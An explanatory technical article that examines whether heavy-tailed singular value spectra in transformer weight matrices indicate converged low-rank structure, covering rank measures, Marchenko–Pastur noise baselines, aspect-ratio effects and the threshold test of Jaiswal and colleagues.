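# Heavy-tailed singular value spectra as a test of converged low-rank structure in neural network weights

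## Singular values, low rank and the two meanings of "heavy tail"

A neural network stores what it learns in weight matrices, arrays of numbers that multiply a signal as it passes through the network. Anyone who wants to shrink a trained network, or retrain only part of it, will want to know whether nearly all of each matrix's effect has settled into a few directions during training. Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights*, judge this from the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They conclude that a matrix has a converged low-rank structure if its singular values have what they call a heavy tail.

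That conclusion makes two claims. "Low-rank" means that a small set of directions accounts for what the matrix does, and "converged" means that further training no longer changes those directions substantially. Singular values from one saved copy of a model are direct evidence only about the first claim. The term "heavy-tailed" is also ambiguous, because Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, had already used it for a different property of the same singular values and drawn a different conclusion from it.

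### Decomposition and truncation

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The v's are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the u's are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the stretching factors. Applying W to an input means multiplying the input's component along each vᵢ by σᵢ, sending the result out along uᵢ, and adding up the results. The number of singular values equals the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions.

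Truncation keeps the r largest pieces and drops the rest. The squared error, summed over all entries, equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other matrix of rank r comes closer to W.

Let B be any rank-r approximation to W. B has only r independent output directions, so it sends some nonzero combination of the r + 1 directions v₁ to vᵣ₊₁ to zero. W stretches that combination by at least σᵣ₊₁, so the largest singular value of W − B is at least σᵣ₊₁. Adding the i − 1 largest singular components of W − B to B gives a matrix of rank at most r + i − 1. The largest singular value of the remainder is the i-th singular value of W − B, and by the same argument it is at least σᵣ₊ᵢ. Squaring these bounds and summing over i shows that the error of B is at least as large as the error of truncation.

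Replacing an m × n matrix with two thin factors of rank r can save storage and arithmetic. The factors hold r(m + n) numbers instead of mn, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix becomes smaller only if r is below 2,048. The theorem applies to the weights and does not guarantee that the network's outputs stay accurate, because squared error counts every input direction equally, while the network's actual inputs are concentrated in some directions more than others.

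### The seven matrices of a transformer block

Large language models stack dozens of near-identical units called transformer blocks. A block in the style of LLaMA, Meta's family of open-weight models, contains seven large projection matrices (*OneComp*, 2026). Four are in the attention part (query, key, value and output), and three are in the feed-forward part (gate, up and down).

Attention lets each token (a word or piece of a word) use information from other tokens. The query and key matrices turn each token's vector into a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how relevant the second token is to the first (*Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, 2026). The value matrix produces the content passed between tokens, which is weighted by that relevance. Several attention operations, called heads, run in parallel. The output matrix projects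 their joined results back to the model's ordinary width (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026).

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. The gate and up matrices both map the token's vector to a wider one. The layer applies a nonlinear function to the gate matrix's output and multiplies the result entry by entry with the up matrix's output, so the gate controls which features pass. The down matrix maps the product back to the original width.

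The seven matrices differ considerably in size. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), the three feed-forward matrices hold 66.8% of a layer's parameters in Llama-2-7B and 80.8% in Llama-3-8B. The four attention matrices in Llama-2-7B are equally large, so the query and key matrices together hold about a sixth of the layer's parameters. This share matters because Jaiswal and colleagues see the clearest low-rank structure in query and key, and some of the least in the feed-forward up and down matrices.

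### Four measures of rank

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero. It doesn't help with trained networks because, as Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out, layer weights always have full rank. In *Cuttlefish*, a method for training networks in low-rank form, they call a matrix "nearly" low-rank when its singular values decay rapidly. Researchers measure this in several ways, and the table applies four measures to a matrix with singular values 10, 5, 1, 1 and 1.

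| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Number of singular values above zero | 5 |
| 90% energy rank | Fewest singular values, largest first, whose squares reach 90% of the sum of all squares | 2 |
| Stable rank | Sum of the squares divided by the largest square | 1.28 |
| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of the singular values | about 3.2 |

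The squared singular values are 100, 25, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 128. The first singular value holds 78% of this energy and the first two hold 97.7%, so the energy rank is 2 at a 90% threshold and 4 at 99%. The stable rank is 128/100 = 1.28. Dividing the singular values by their sum, 18, gives shares of 0.556 and 0.278 and three shares of 0.056. The entropy of these shares is 1.164, and the effective rank is its exponential, 3.20.

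The same matrix therefore has rank 5, 2 or barely more than 1, depending on the measure, so calling it "low-rank" means little unless the measure is given. The measures differ mostly in how they weight the three small singular values, which make up a sixth of the total in the unsquared shares behind the effective rank but only 2.3% of the energy, which uses squared values. Entropy can also be computed either way. Martin and Mahoney compute a matrix entropy from squared singular values, and the exponential of the entropy of those squared shares would be 1.87 for this matrix.

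The names of these measures are also used inconsistently. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed the entropy-based measure in 2007 as a real-valued extension of rank. But *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes that stable rank is also called "effective rank" and "numerical rank". *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) compares more variants, including the nuclear rank, which is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest and would be 1.8 in the example.

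Effective rank is close to 1 when a single direction dominates the matrix, and it equals the exact rank when all nonzero singular values are equal (*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, 2026). In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) prefer it to stable rank because one dominant singular value can keep stable rank near 1 while many other directions remain active. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 100 and a hundred of 5 has a stable rank of 1.25 and an effective rank of about 73.

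They also tested the measure by truncating matrices in one of their LLaMA models. Cutting each matrix to its effective rank preserved quality, but cutting further reduced it sharply. They had trained that model with a penalty that drives small singular values toward zero, so the same cut-off may not work for an ordinarily trained model.

Energy can be a very poor guide to function. In the small models of *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), truncation to rank 50 kept about 88% of the energy but left performance at chance. Performance began to recover only around rank 80 to 100.

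### The untrained matrix as a baseline

Training starts from random numbers, and a random matrix already has a spectrum with a definite shape. Suppose that W has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and that its entries are independent with mean zero and variance s². Write Q for the ratio N/M, and let λ stand for the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values divided by N. For large matrices their density approaches the Marchenko–Pastur distribution:

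ρ(λ) = (Q / 2πs²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ, with edges λ± = s²(1 ± 1/√Q)²

The density is a single hump between the two edges and zero outside them. For a square matrix, the edges are 0 and 4s², and the density of the singular values themselves is shaped like a quarter circle.

The sorted singular values of a random square matrix fall gradually, and the one halfway down the list is still about 40% of the largest. The stable rank of such a matrix is only a quarter of its exact rank, because the average eigenvalue is s² and the largest is 4s². An untrained 4,096 × 4,096 matrix therefore has a stable rank of about 1,024, so a similar value in a trained matrix of the same size is not evidence that training has concentrated the spectrum.

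Training a small network leaves most of this picture in place. Martin and Mahoney trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and compared a 512 × 512 weight matrix before and after training. The main body of the spectrum, called the bulk, kept roughly the same height and width, but a few eigenvalues, called spikes, moved beyond its edge. The upper end of the spectrum was near 3.2 before training, and the largest eigenvalue was about 7.2 afterwards. The stable rank fell by about half, almost entirely because the largest eigenvalue doubled while the total energy hardly changed. The stable rank can therefore fall because the largest eigenvalues grow, even when the rest of the spectrum does not shrink.

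Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, found the same bulk and outliers in a similar network and also examined the singular vectors. For most of them, they could not reject the hypothesis that the entries were pure noise. Only the vectors with large singular values clearly departed from it. This suggests that the learned content is low-rank even though the full matrix is not, since the random bulk still holds energy. They also warn that a network can learn from a randomly generated teacher network and store what it learned in weights that look perfectly random, so a direction that matches the random baseline does not necessarily contain nothing learned.

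### A steep sorted spectrum and a power-law tail

Jaiswal and colleagues use "heavy tail" to describe a shape in a plot of sorted singular values. The horizontal axis is the position in the list, from 1 to 4,096, and the vertical axis is the normalised singular value. Each panel covers one type of matrix in LLaMA-2 7B, with one curve for each of the model's 32 blocks. For query and key matrices, the curves drop sharply near the left edge and stay low across the rest of the panel. In most of the query matrices, fewer than 400 of the 4,096 normalised values reach 0.175. A plainer name for this heavy-tailed shape is a steep sorted spectrum. For up and down matrices, the curves descend slowly and many values stay sizeable.

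Jaiswal and colleagues infer from a steep sorted spectrum that a few singular vectors can replace the matrix with little reconstruction error. They turn this into a threshold test that sorts matrices into low-rank components (LRCs) and non-low-rank components (N-LRCs). They connect the spectrum to convergence less directly, by arguing that the gradients, which set the direction of each weight update, come to lie in a small and stable subspace during training. Since the final weights are essentially accumulated gradients, a matrix whose gradients settled early should end up low-rank.

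They observed this in a LLaMA model with 130 million parameters, where the matrices with stabilising gradients were the ones that developed steep spectra. The LLaMA-2 7B curves come from a finished checkpoint with no training history, so calling that model "converged" is an extrapolation from the smaller run, supported by measurements of the curvature of the loss.

Martin and Mahoney instead plot a histogram of the eigenvalues, with eigenvalue size on the horizontal axis and density on the vertical axis. When both axes are logarithmic, a power-law tail falls along a straight line because the density is roughly proportional to λ^−α. A smaller α gives a shallower line and a heavier tail. In the three fully connected layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, they fitted α values of about 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02. They could find no good Marchenko–Pastur fit for the second of these layers.

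They infer the quality of training from the tail. According to their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, a power-law tail shows that training has built strong correlations into the weights at every scale, and they expect one in all large, well-optimised networks. Later work in this tradition uses alpha to measure how well a model has been trained. *SETOL* (2025) associates an alpha of 2 with ideal learning. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the usual ranges: 2 to 4 for a well-regularised model, below 2 for overfitting and rank collapse, and above 4 for a layer that is under-trained and close to random. Whether the tails follow a power law is disputed, since Thamm and colleagues found that most of the tails they tested did not.

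In the sorted plot, the large singular values are on the left and the apparent tail consists of thousands of small ones, whereas in the histogram the tail is on the right and consists of the large eigenvalues. A matrix with ten equal nonzero singular values and zeros everywhere else could be truncated to rank ten without error, but it would have no power-law tail. Martin and Mahoney report that heavy-tailed layers keep their full exact rank and that no size scale separates signal from noise in them, so there is no natural place to truncate their spectra. The amount of energy in the largest values of a power-law spectrum depends on alpha and the size of the matrix.

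The two readings also lead to opposite judgments of a matrix that has collapsed onto a single direction. A steeper spectrum is better for compression, so this matrix would easily pass a truncation test, but it would count as a training failure under heavy-tailed self-regularization. Martin and Mahoney describe a pathological phase, rank collapse, in which one or a few huge eigenvalues dominate and the rest of the matrix loses nearly all its rank. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) likewise states that the best exponent is not simply the smallest.

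The shared phrase has already led to opposite conclusions about one model. *SMoA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a fine-tuning method, also examines LLaMA-2 7B and reports a heavy tail, meaning that a substantial fraction of the singular values lies beyond the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. It concludes that the weights are numerically close to full rank and that updates confined to a few directions miss useful signal. Its evidence is that directions in this tail align more closely with the network's activations than bulk directions do. But values above the upper edge of the bulk are the largest in the matrix, and truncation keeps the largest values first, so the case against low rank depends on how many of them there are.

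## Choosing and preparing the matrix before reading its spectrum

Analysts can decompose several arrays from a trained layer, and their spectra can differ sharply. The analyst has to pick one, allow for its shape, and work out the spectrum that pure noise of that shape would produce. A mistake in any of these steps affects both the threshold test and the power-law fit.

### The weights or their change

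Anyone planning to truncate a weight matrix W should decompose W itself, since that is the matrix truncation replaces. To see what training added, it is often better to decompose the change W − W₀, where W₀ is the matrix before training.

Thamm and colleagues showed the difference with a network trained in the "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move. Its second hidden layer kept an almost unchanged Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, yet the network classified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 55.2% for a normally trained version. The random initial weights hid the learned part in the spectrum, but in the weight change, the vectors with the largest singular values clearly differed from noise. This layer held only a little of what the network had learned, though, since resetting it to its initial values lowered accuracy only to 42.3%.

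In fine-tuning, W₀ is the pretrained matrix, and the case for examining the change from it is stronger. *GRRR* (2026) compares language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, the stage that adapts a pretrained model to instructions or reasoning tasks. The singular values hardly changed, even where the models behaved differently. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports the same for most of a set of vision models. If an update rotates the singular vectors but leaves the singular values unchanged, comparing the spectra before and after will not reveal it.

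A rank count for the change also needs to be compared with the count for noise. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that about 2,000 of 4,096 singular vectors hold 90% of the energy in a language model's weights, and that the change from further training on code has a similar spectrum. In the small models of *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, the change since initialisation needed roughly half of the full rank to hold 90% of its energy and 77–80% to hold 99%. But a square matrix of pure noise needs 51% and 77% of its full rank for the same energy levels, so these counts alone cannot separate learned structure from noise.

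The top of the spectrum is more informative. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) cites updates that reach 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank, but finds that fine-tuning updates are concentrated in their largest singular values far more than noise is. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) describes a similar mixture, in which a compact group of dominant directions forms during training while a substantial tail remains.

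Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can add noise to the change W − W₀, where W₀ is the initial matrix and W is the trained one. If training leaves a fraction c of W₀ and adds a learned part S, then W = cW₀ + S and the change is W − W₀ = S − (1 − c)W₀. When c is near zero, the change contains almost all of W₀ with its sign reversed.

The settings in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* make this a serious possibility. Its smallest model had the weakest decay and trained for about 157,000 steps. At a constant learning rate, decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights to less than a millionth of their size. The truncation tests reduced the rank of the change, W − W₀, and added the result back to W₀, which would leave some initial noise in the network. That may explain part of the failure at low rank. Subtracting cW₀ instead of W₀ avoids the problem, with c estimated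 by regressing the entries of W on those of W₀.

Developers seldom publish initial weights, so there is often no choice of which matrix to use. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) could restore layers of the language model Pythia-1B to their initial values, but for other pretrained models they had to draw new random ones.

### Fused matrices, heads and convolutions

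Some models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, store the query, key and value matrices as one fused array. Stacking them gives a matrix F with FᵀF = QᵀQ + KᵀK + VᵀV, so the spectrum of F is not the union of the three spectra. If the query matrix had 100 nonzero singular values and the value matrix had 4,096, F would also have 4,096, and this count would hide the query matrix's low rank. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) therefore examines the three matrices separately in Pythia, BERT and Llama-3.1-8B.

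The query matrix stacks the matrices of all attention heads, so a few heads with large weights can supply most of its top singular values. In LLaMA-2 7B, each head's slice is 128 × 4,096, so its rank cannot exceed 128 even before training. The whole matrix is the natural unit for compressing stored weights, but a single head is better for studying what one attention operation has learned.

A convolution's weights can be arranged as a matrix in several ways because they have four dimensions: input channels, output channels, filter height, and filter width. Thamm and colleagues use the largest dimension as the rows and flatten the other three into columns. They call this somewhat arbitrary but found that similar procedures gave the same qualitative results. For a 3 × 3 convolution with 256 input and 512 output channels, their method produces a 512 × 2,304 matrix. Splitting the same weights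 by filter position instead produces nine 512 × 256 matrices. The aspect ratios are 4.5 and 2, a large enough difference to change the spectrum of pure noise.

### How shape changes the spectrum

An N × M random matrix with N ≥ M and independent entries of standard deviation s maps a fixed unit vector to N entries of standard deviation s, so the output has length about s√N. Choosing the unit vector after seeing the matrix gives M coordinates to adjust, which can lengthen or shorten the output by about s√M. The singular values of a large random matrix therefore run from s(√N − √M) to s(√N + √M). Squaring these limits and dividing by N gives the Marchenko–Pastur edges s²(1 ± 1/√Q)², where Q = N/M.

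For an untrained square matrix, Q is 1 and the edges are 0 and 4s². For an untrained 4-to-1 matrix, they are s²(1 − ½)² = 0.25s² and s²(1 + ½)² = 2.25s². The smallest singular value of the 4-to-1 matrix is a third of its largest, while that of the square matrix is close to zero.

The table applies the formula to matrix shapes from LLaMA models. All values are for pure noise. A matrix that is wider than it is tall has the same singular values as its transpose.

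| Matrix | Shape | Aspect ratio | Smallest singular value as share of largest | Stable rank as share of full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, LLaMA-2 7B | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1 | about 0 | 25% |
| Up, LLaMA-2 7B | 11,008 × 4,096 | 2.7 | 24% | 39% |
| Query, key and value stacked, LLaMA-2 7B | 12,288 × 4,096 | 3 | 27% | 40% |
| Key, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4 | 33% | 44% |
| One query head, LLaMA-2 7B | 128 × 4,096 | 32 | 70% | 72% |

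Part of the contrast that Jaiswal and colleagues saw between query and up matrices would therefore exist before training, because the matrices have different shapes. In a random matrix with the shape of the up matrix, every singular value is at least 0.24 times the largest. In a random square matrix, about 22% of the singular values are below 0.175 times the largest. But shape cannot explain the spectra of the query matrices, because most of them have fewer than 10% of their values above that threshold, compared with about 78% in a random square matrix.

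A matrix's shape also determines whether learned structure can be detected among its smallest singular values. A random square matrix already has singular values close to zero, so an unusually small one does not stand out. A random rectangular matrix has a gap between zero and its smallest singular values, so a value in that gap can indicate learned structure. Staats and colleagues found such values in the key and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, and the corresponding singular vectors overlapped with the directions of the network's activations.

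### Sampling at a fixed aspect ratio

In the power-law tradition, a narrower spectrum produces a larger alpha, which analysts take as a sign of poor training. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, show that elongated layers can get this label because of their shape alone. One example is the 512 × 100 final layer of an image classifier with 100 classes. Their correction, called FARMS, measures every layer through windows of the same shape:

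1. Choose one aspect ratio for the whole network, usually 1. For LLaMA-7B the preferred window was 2,000 × 2,000.
2. Slide the window over each matrix to obtain overlapping submatrices, for example at 10 × 10 positions.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of each submatrix.
4. Pool these eigenvalues into one density for the layer and fit alpha to it.

For convolutions, they place the window on each filter position's matrix, pool the eigenvalues across filter positions, and average the alphas across window positions.

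The cleanest test uses freshly initialised networks, where every layer is equally untrained. In ResNet-34 and VGG-19, two image classifiers, the usual method gave some layers much larger alphas than others, and the final layer's alpha rose as the network got wider. With FARMS, the alphas were nearly equal across layers and width had no visible effect. In a second test, Hu and colleagues trained small networks of various widths to imitate a known target. The correlation between alpha and the weights' alignment with the target was −0.89 with FARMS and −0.51 without it.

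The practical gains are less consistent. Hu and colleagues added FARMS to AlphaPruning, a method that sets more weights to zero in blocks with larger alphas. With 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights removed, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 96.0 to 79.4, though the model was badly damaged in both cases. With 70% removed, perplexity fell from 18.66 to 18.53, which is less than the variation between runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, FARMS made perplexity worse in four of eight settings.

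FARMS was also tested in a training method that sets each layer's learning rate from its alpha. When that method covered every layer of VGG-19, FARMS raised accuracy from 73.2% to 74.3%. Without FARMS, the original method had already reached 74.2% when the awkwardly shaped layers were left out.

A learned component of rank one extends over the whole matrix and so survives in the windows, as Hu and colleagues argue, but it is harder to detect there because each window covers only part of the matrix. If the component's weight is spread evenly, cutting a square matrix of side N to a window of side k multiplies the component's strength by k/N and the noise edge by √(k/N). In a 2,000-wide window on a 4,096-wide matrix, the component loses 30% of its strength relative to the noise. A singular value that stood 30% above the noise edge in the full matrix would stand only about 8% above it in the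 window, and one that stood 5% above it would fall back into the bulk.

This fits the results with smaller windows. Windows of 500 gave LLaMA-7B perplexities between 88 and 99, hardly better than no correction, while windows of 2,000 gave 79 to 87. FARMS is therefore a tool for comparing layers, and the truncation rank has to come from the full matrix.

### Fitting the noise baseline

The Marchenko–Pastur edges depend on the variance of the noise, and the variance at initialisation is usually wrong for a trained matrix. Weight decay shrinks the random bulk, so edges computed from the initial variance lie too far out, and learned outliers can fall inside them. Staats and colleagues use each matrix's own variance because, they note, some Llama matrices are strongly regularised.

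In a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Mason-Williams and colleagues use this to show that the absolute size of singular values is not a reliable measure of quality. Rescaling does not change alpha or stable rank, because they depend only on ratios between singular values.

However, the matrix's own variance includes the learned part as well as the noise. If outliers account for 20% of the energy in a square matrix, the estimated variance is 25% too high and the singular-value edge about 12% too high. Small outliers are then mistaken for part of the bulk.

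Two methods fit the bulk instead. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) excludes the top and bottom 20% of the singular values and fits the noise scale by matching the rest to the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Gaussian broadening smooths the singular values into a curve and fits the distribution to it by least squares. Thamm and colleagues use a looser version, fixing the lower edge at the smallest observed value and fitting the upper edge and the variance separately. This gives an estimate of how much of the spectrum is still random.

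It also helps to run the chosen measurement on random matrices of the same shape. Mason-Williams and colleagues did this with 10,000 random initialisations of a 512 × 512 layer. A small but non-negligible share had an alpha between 2 and 6, the range that the power-law literature associates with good training.

### Separating signal from the bulk

Random-matrix thresholding models W as a low-rank signal plus independent noise and counts the singular values above the noise edge as signal. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) tested how well this works in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*. They place the threshold slightly above the theoretical edge because the largest singular value of a finite noise matrix fluctuates. With their setting, the adjustment raises the squared threshold by only about 0.1% for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

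Noise also distorts the signal that passes. Write τ for s√N and θ for a singular value of the true signal. In a large matrix, it appears in W as

γ = √((θ² + τ²)(θ² + τ²/Q)) / θ

provided that θ is larger than τ/Q^¼. Below that limit it produces no outlier. In a square matrix the limit is τ and the noise edge is 2τ, so a learned component up to half as large as the edge can go undetected.

In their synthetic test, Nishikawa and colleagues added noise with τ = 1 to a rank-2 signal with singular values 3 and 2, using 2-to-1 matrices from 100 × 200 to 500 × 1,000. The formula puts the observed singular values at 3.25 and 2.37, above the noise edge of 1.71. The squared cosine between the true and recovered singular vectors, averaged over 100 noise matrices at each size, was about 0.94 for the stronger component and 0.86 for the weaker, so even components well above the noise edge were somewhat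 tilted. Both averages were within about 0.001 of the theoretical values.

They then trained three kinds of image classifier (a multilayer perceptron, LeNet and AlexNet) on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They scored each threshold by averaging the estimated squared cosines of the retained components, giving more weight to those further above the threshold. When they varied the number of components retained in one layer, the score's correlation with test accuracy was 0.85 to 0.93.

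BEMA and Gaussian broadening kept similar numbers of singular values. In the perceptron's second layer, which has 512, BEMA kept 20 and Gaussian broadening kept 17 for MNIST, and they kept 95 and 112 for CIFAR-10. Nishikawa and colleagues also truncated every layer of a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 76.3% with either method and 76.4% with the better-scoring method chosen for each layer. An earlier algorithm that learns the ranks reached 72.6% with less compression.

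Removing the supposed noise, the singular values inside the Marchenko–Pastur range, sometimes reduced accuracy. In the MNIST perceptron, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%. The number of outliers is therefore a reasonable first guess at the rank, but the truncated network still needs testing. These experiments also covered only small networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas large language models are normally trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

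### Cost and numerical precision

A full decomposition takes on the order of NM² operations, so doubling both dimensions requires about eight times as many. This is manageable for matrices with several thousand rows. Hu and colleagues report that the ordinary method took 2.65 seconds of weight analysis per pruning experiment for LLaMA-7B on eight L40 GPUs. FARMS took 6.1 seconds with five large windows and 134.5 seconds with a 15 × 15 grid of 2,000-wide windows. Skipping the singular vectors saves time when only the spectrum is needed.

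Computing the eigenvalues of WᵀW is a common shortcut for finding the singular values of W, but it loses the small ones. A singular value 10⁻⁴ times the largest becomes an eigenvalue 10⁻⁸ times the largest, which is below the resolution of 32-bit arithmetic. The shortcut is safe for the upper tail, but exact rank and the bottom of the spectrum should come from a singular value decomposition of W itself.

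Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. Rounding to bfloat16 typically changes a weight by 0.15%, and these errors act much like an added random matrix with small entries. The large singular values hardly change, but a matrix of exactly low rank will usually have full rank after rounding. Converting to 32 bits before the decomposition prevents further loss but doesn't restore the lost digits.

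Small weight changes are much more vulnerable to rounding error. If fine-tuning alters the weights by 0.2% and the developer saves the result in bfloat16, the rounding error is nearly as large as the change, so the change will look closer to full rank than it was.

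## The threshold test on sorted singular values

Jaiswal and colleagues' test uses only a trained model's weights, with no training data, and requires one singular value decomposition per matrix. Its main setting is the target rank reduction for the whole model. The test assigns each matrix a rank and labels it either a low-rank component (LRC) or a non-low-rank component (N-LRC).

### The procedure

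1. Decompose each projection matrix and sort its singular values from largest to smallest.
2. Normalise each list by dividing it by its largest value, so that every list starts at 1.
3. Choose a target reduction for the whole model, such as 50%. Jaiswal and colleagues call this the effective rank reduction (ERR), although it has nothing to do with the entropy-based effective rank.
4. Find the single threshold k that puts this share of the model's normalised singular values below it:

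 Σₗ (number of values in Sₗ below k) / Σₗ (number of values in Sₗ) ≈ ERR

Here Sₗ is the normalised list for matrix l, and both sums run over all the matrices. The rank r of each matrix is the number of its values at or above k. A matrix is an LRC if r is less than half its full rank, and an N-LRC otherwise.

Jaiswal and colleagues then replace each LRC with two thin factors of rank r. They leave the N-LRCs at full rank or reduce them only slightly.

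The paper finds k by raising it from 0 in steps of 0.005 until the reduction reaches the target. It gives the grid as `np.linspace(0, 1, 0.005)`, which fails in NumPy because the third argument is the number of points. `np.arange(0, 1, 0.005)` produces the intended steps. The search is unnecessary, though, because k is a quantile of the singular values. LLaMA-2 7B has 224 projection matrices with 4,096 singular values each, and the k for a 50% target is the median of all 917,504 values.

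That median is 0.175, the threshold at which most of the query matrices keep fewer than 400 values. *From GaLore to WeLore* (Jaiswal, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, lists thresholds for LLaMA-2 7B that rise from 0.065 for a 10% target to 0.260 for a 70% target. The thresholds for the 13B model are similar, such as 0.180 for a 50% target. Jaiswal and colleagues also published the singular values of both models, so anyone can try another target without repeating the decompositions.

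### What the normalisation divides by

Jaiswal and colleagues call the singular values "normalized" without giving a formula, but their numbers rule out two common choices. A threshold of 0.175 removes half of the values, so an average of 2,048 per matrix reach it. At most five per matrix could reach it if each list were scaled to sum to 1, and at most 32 could if the squares summed to 1.

Dividing by the largest value and min–max scaling, which also shifts the smallest value to 0, are both consistent with these numbers and with the plots, whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 1. The two methods agree for a square matrix whose smallest singular value is close to zero, but they differ for elongated matrices. In a random matrix with the shape of the up matrix, a threshold of 0.175 removes no values after division by the largest value, but about 16% of them after min–max scaling, so anyone comparing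 ranks across implementations should check which method each one uses. The calculations below divide by the largest value.

### Why the cut-off is one half

Factorising a square matrix saves storage only below the cut-off of one half. Two rank-r factors of an n × n matrix hold 2nr numbers, which is less than n² only if r < n/2.

At r = 400, the factors of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix hold 3.3 million numbers instead of 16.8 million, so a 90% cut in rank gives an 80% cut in storage.

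Factorising an m × n matrix saves storage whenever r < mn/(m + n), so elongated matrices save storage up to a higher fraction of full rank than square ones. For the 11,008 × 4,096 up matrix, the limit is 2,985, or 73% of full rank. An up matrix with r = 2,500 would take 16% less storage when factorised, but the rule would label it an N-LRC. The rule is therefore too strict for the feed-forward matrices if the goal is to save storage.

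Nothing in a spectrum changes at half rank, so the half-rank cut-off is not evidence of what the matrix learned or whether it has stopped changing. The published code sets the cut-off with an adjustable parameter called `min_ratio`.

The rank reduction and parameter reduction of the whole model also differ. Jaiswal and colleagues report that a 50% rank reduction leaves LLaMA-2 7B with 4.54 billion of its 6.74 billion parameters, or 67%. Matrices that miss the cut-off save no parameters if they stay in their original form, and an LRC factored at rank r keeps a larger fraction of its original storage than of its full rank.

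### The label depends on the rest of the model

The target fixes the total number of singular values removed from the model, so removing 3,000 more from one matrix means removing 3,000 fewer from the others combined. The same matrix could therefore be an LRC in one model and an N-LRC in another.

The target can also force some matrices to pass, even before training. All the projection matrices in LLaMA-2 7B have 4,096 singular values, so with a 50% target, at least one must lose more than half of them unless every matrix loses exactly half.

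For an untrained model with the matrix shapes of LLaMA-2 7B, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution predicts a threshold of about 0.50 at a 50% target. Each of the four square attention matrices would lose about 61% of its singular values and be classified as an LRC, while each of the three feed-forward matrices would lose about 36% and be classified as an N-LRC. The test would therefore separate attention from feed-forward matrices in a random model purely because of their shapes.

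Matrix shape can't explain the whole pattern in the trained model, because the value matrices keep far more singular values than the query and key matrices, which are also square. The threshold falls from about 0.50 in the random model to 0.175 in the trained one, so a typical singular value is much smaller relative to the largest in its matrix. This could be because a few hundred strong directions now dominate many weak ones, which is what a compression method needs, or because one singular value has grown while the others have hardly changed.

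### A false positive: one spike on noise

Take a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of pure noise, scaled so that its singular values run from 0 to 2. The share of them below a value x is

F(x) = (1/π) · [(x/2)·√(4 − x²) + 2 arcsin(x/2)]

The largest singular value is 2, so k = 0.175 corresponds to a cut-off of 0.35. F(0.35) is 0.22, so the cut-off removes 22% of the singular values and leaves about 3,188. The test correctly classifies the matrix as an N-LRC.

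Adding a rank-one component of strength 9.9 would produce a singular value of 10, since noise inflates the value slightly. The rest of the spectrum hardly changes, but the new largest value raises the cut-off to 1.75. F(1.75) is 0.948, so about 95% of the values fall below the cut-off. The spike and 213 noise values remain above it, so r is 214 and the matrix is an LRC.

Truncating the matrix to rank 214 would discard about 80% of its squared norm, even though its sorted spectrum looks steep. The noise has a squared norm of about 4,095 and the spike adds 100, for a total of 4,195. Truncation removes the noise singular values below 1.75, which account for about 3,364, or 82% of the noise's squared norm.

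A much smaller spike is enough to change the label. The matrix becomes an LRC once the cut-off passes the median noise value, 0.81, which happens when the spike reaches 4.6. A spike of that size holds only about 0.5% of the squared norm. Truncating to half rank at that point discards about 11% of the squared norm, which is a modest loss, but the loss grows quickly as the spike gets larger.

The label also depends on the target. The table shows the noise matrix's label under the published thresholds for LLaMA-2 7B, with and without the spike of 10.

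| Target reduction | k | r, noise alone | r, noise and spike | Label with spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.065 | 3,757 | 2,432 | N-LRC |
| 20% | 0.084 | 3,658 | 1,972 | LRC |
| 30% | 0.115 | 3,498 | 1,273 | LRC |
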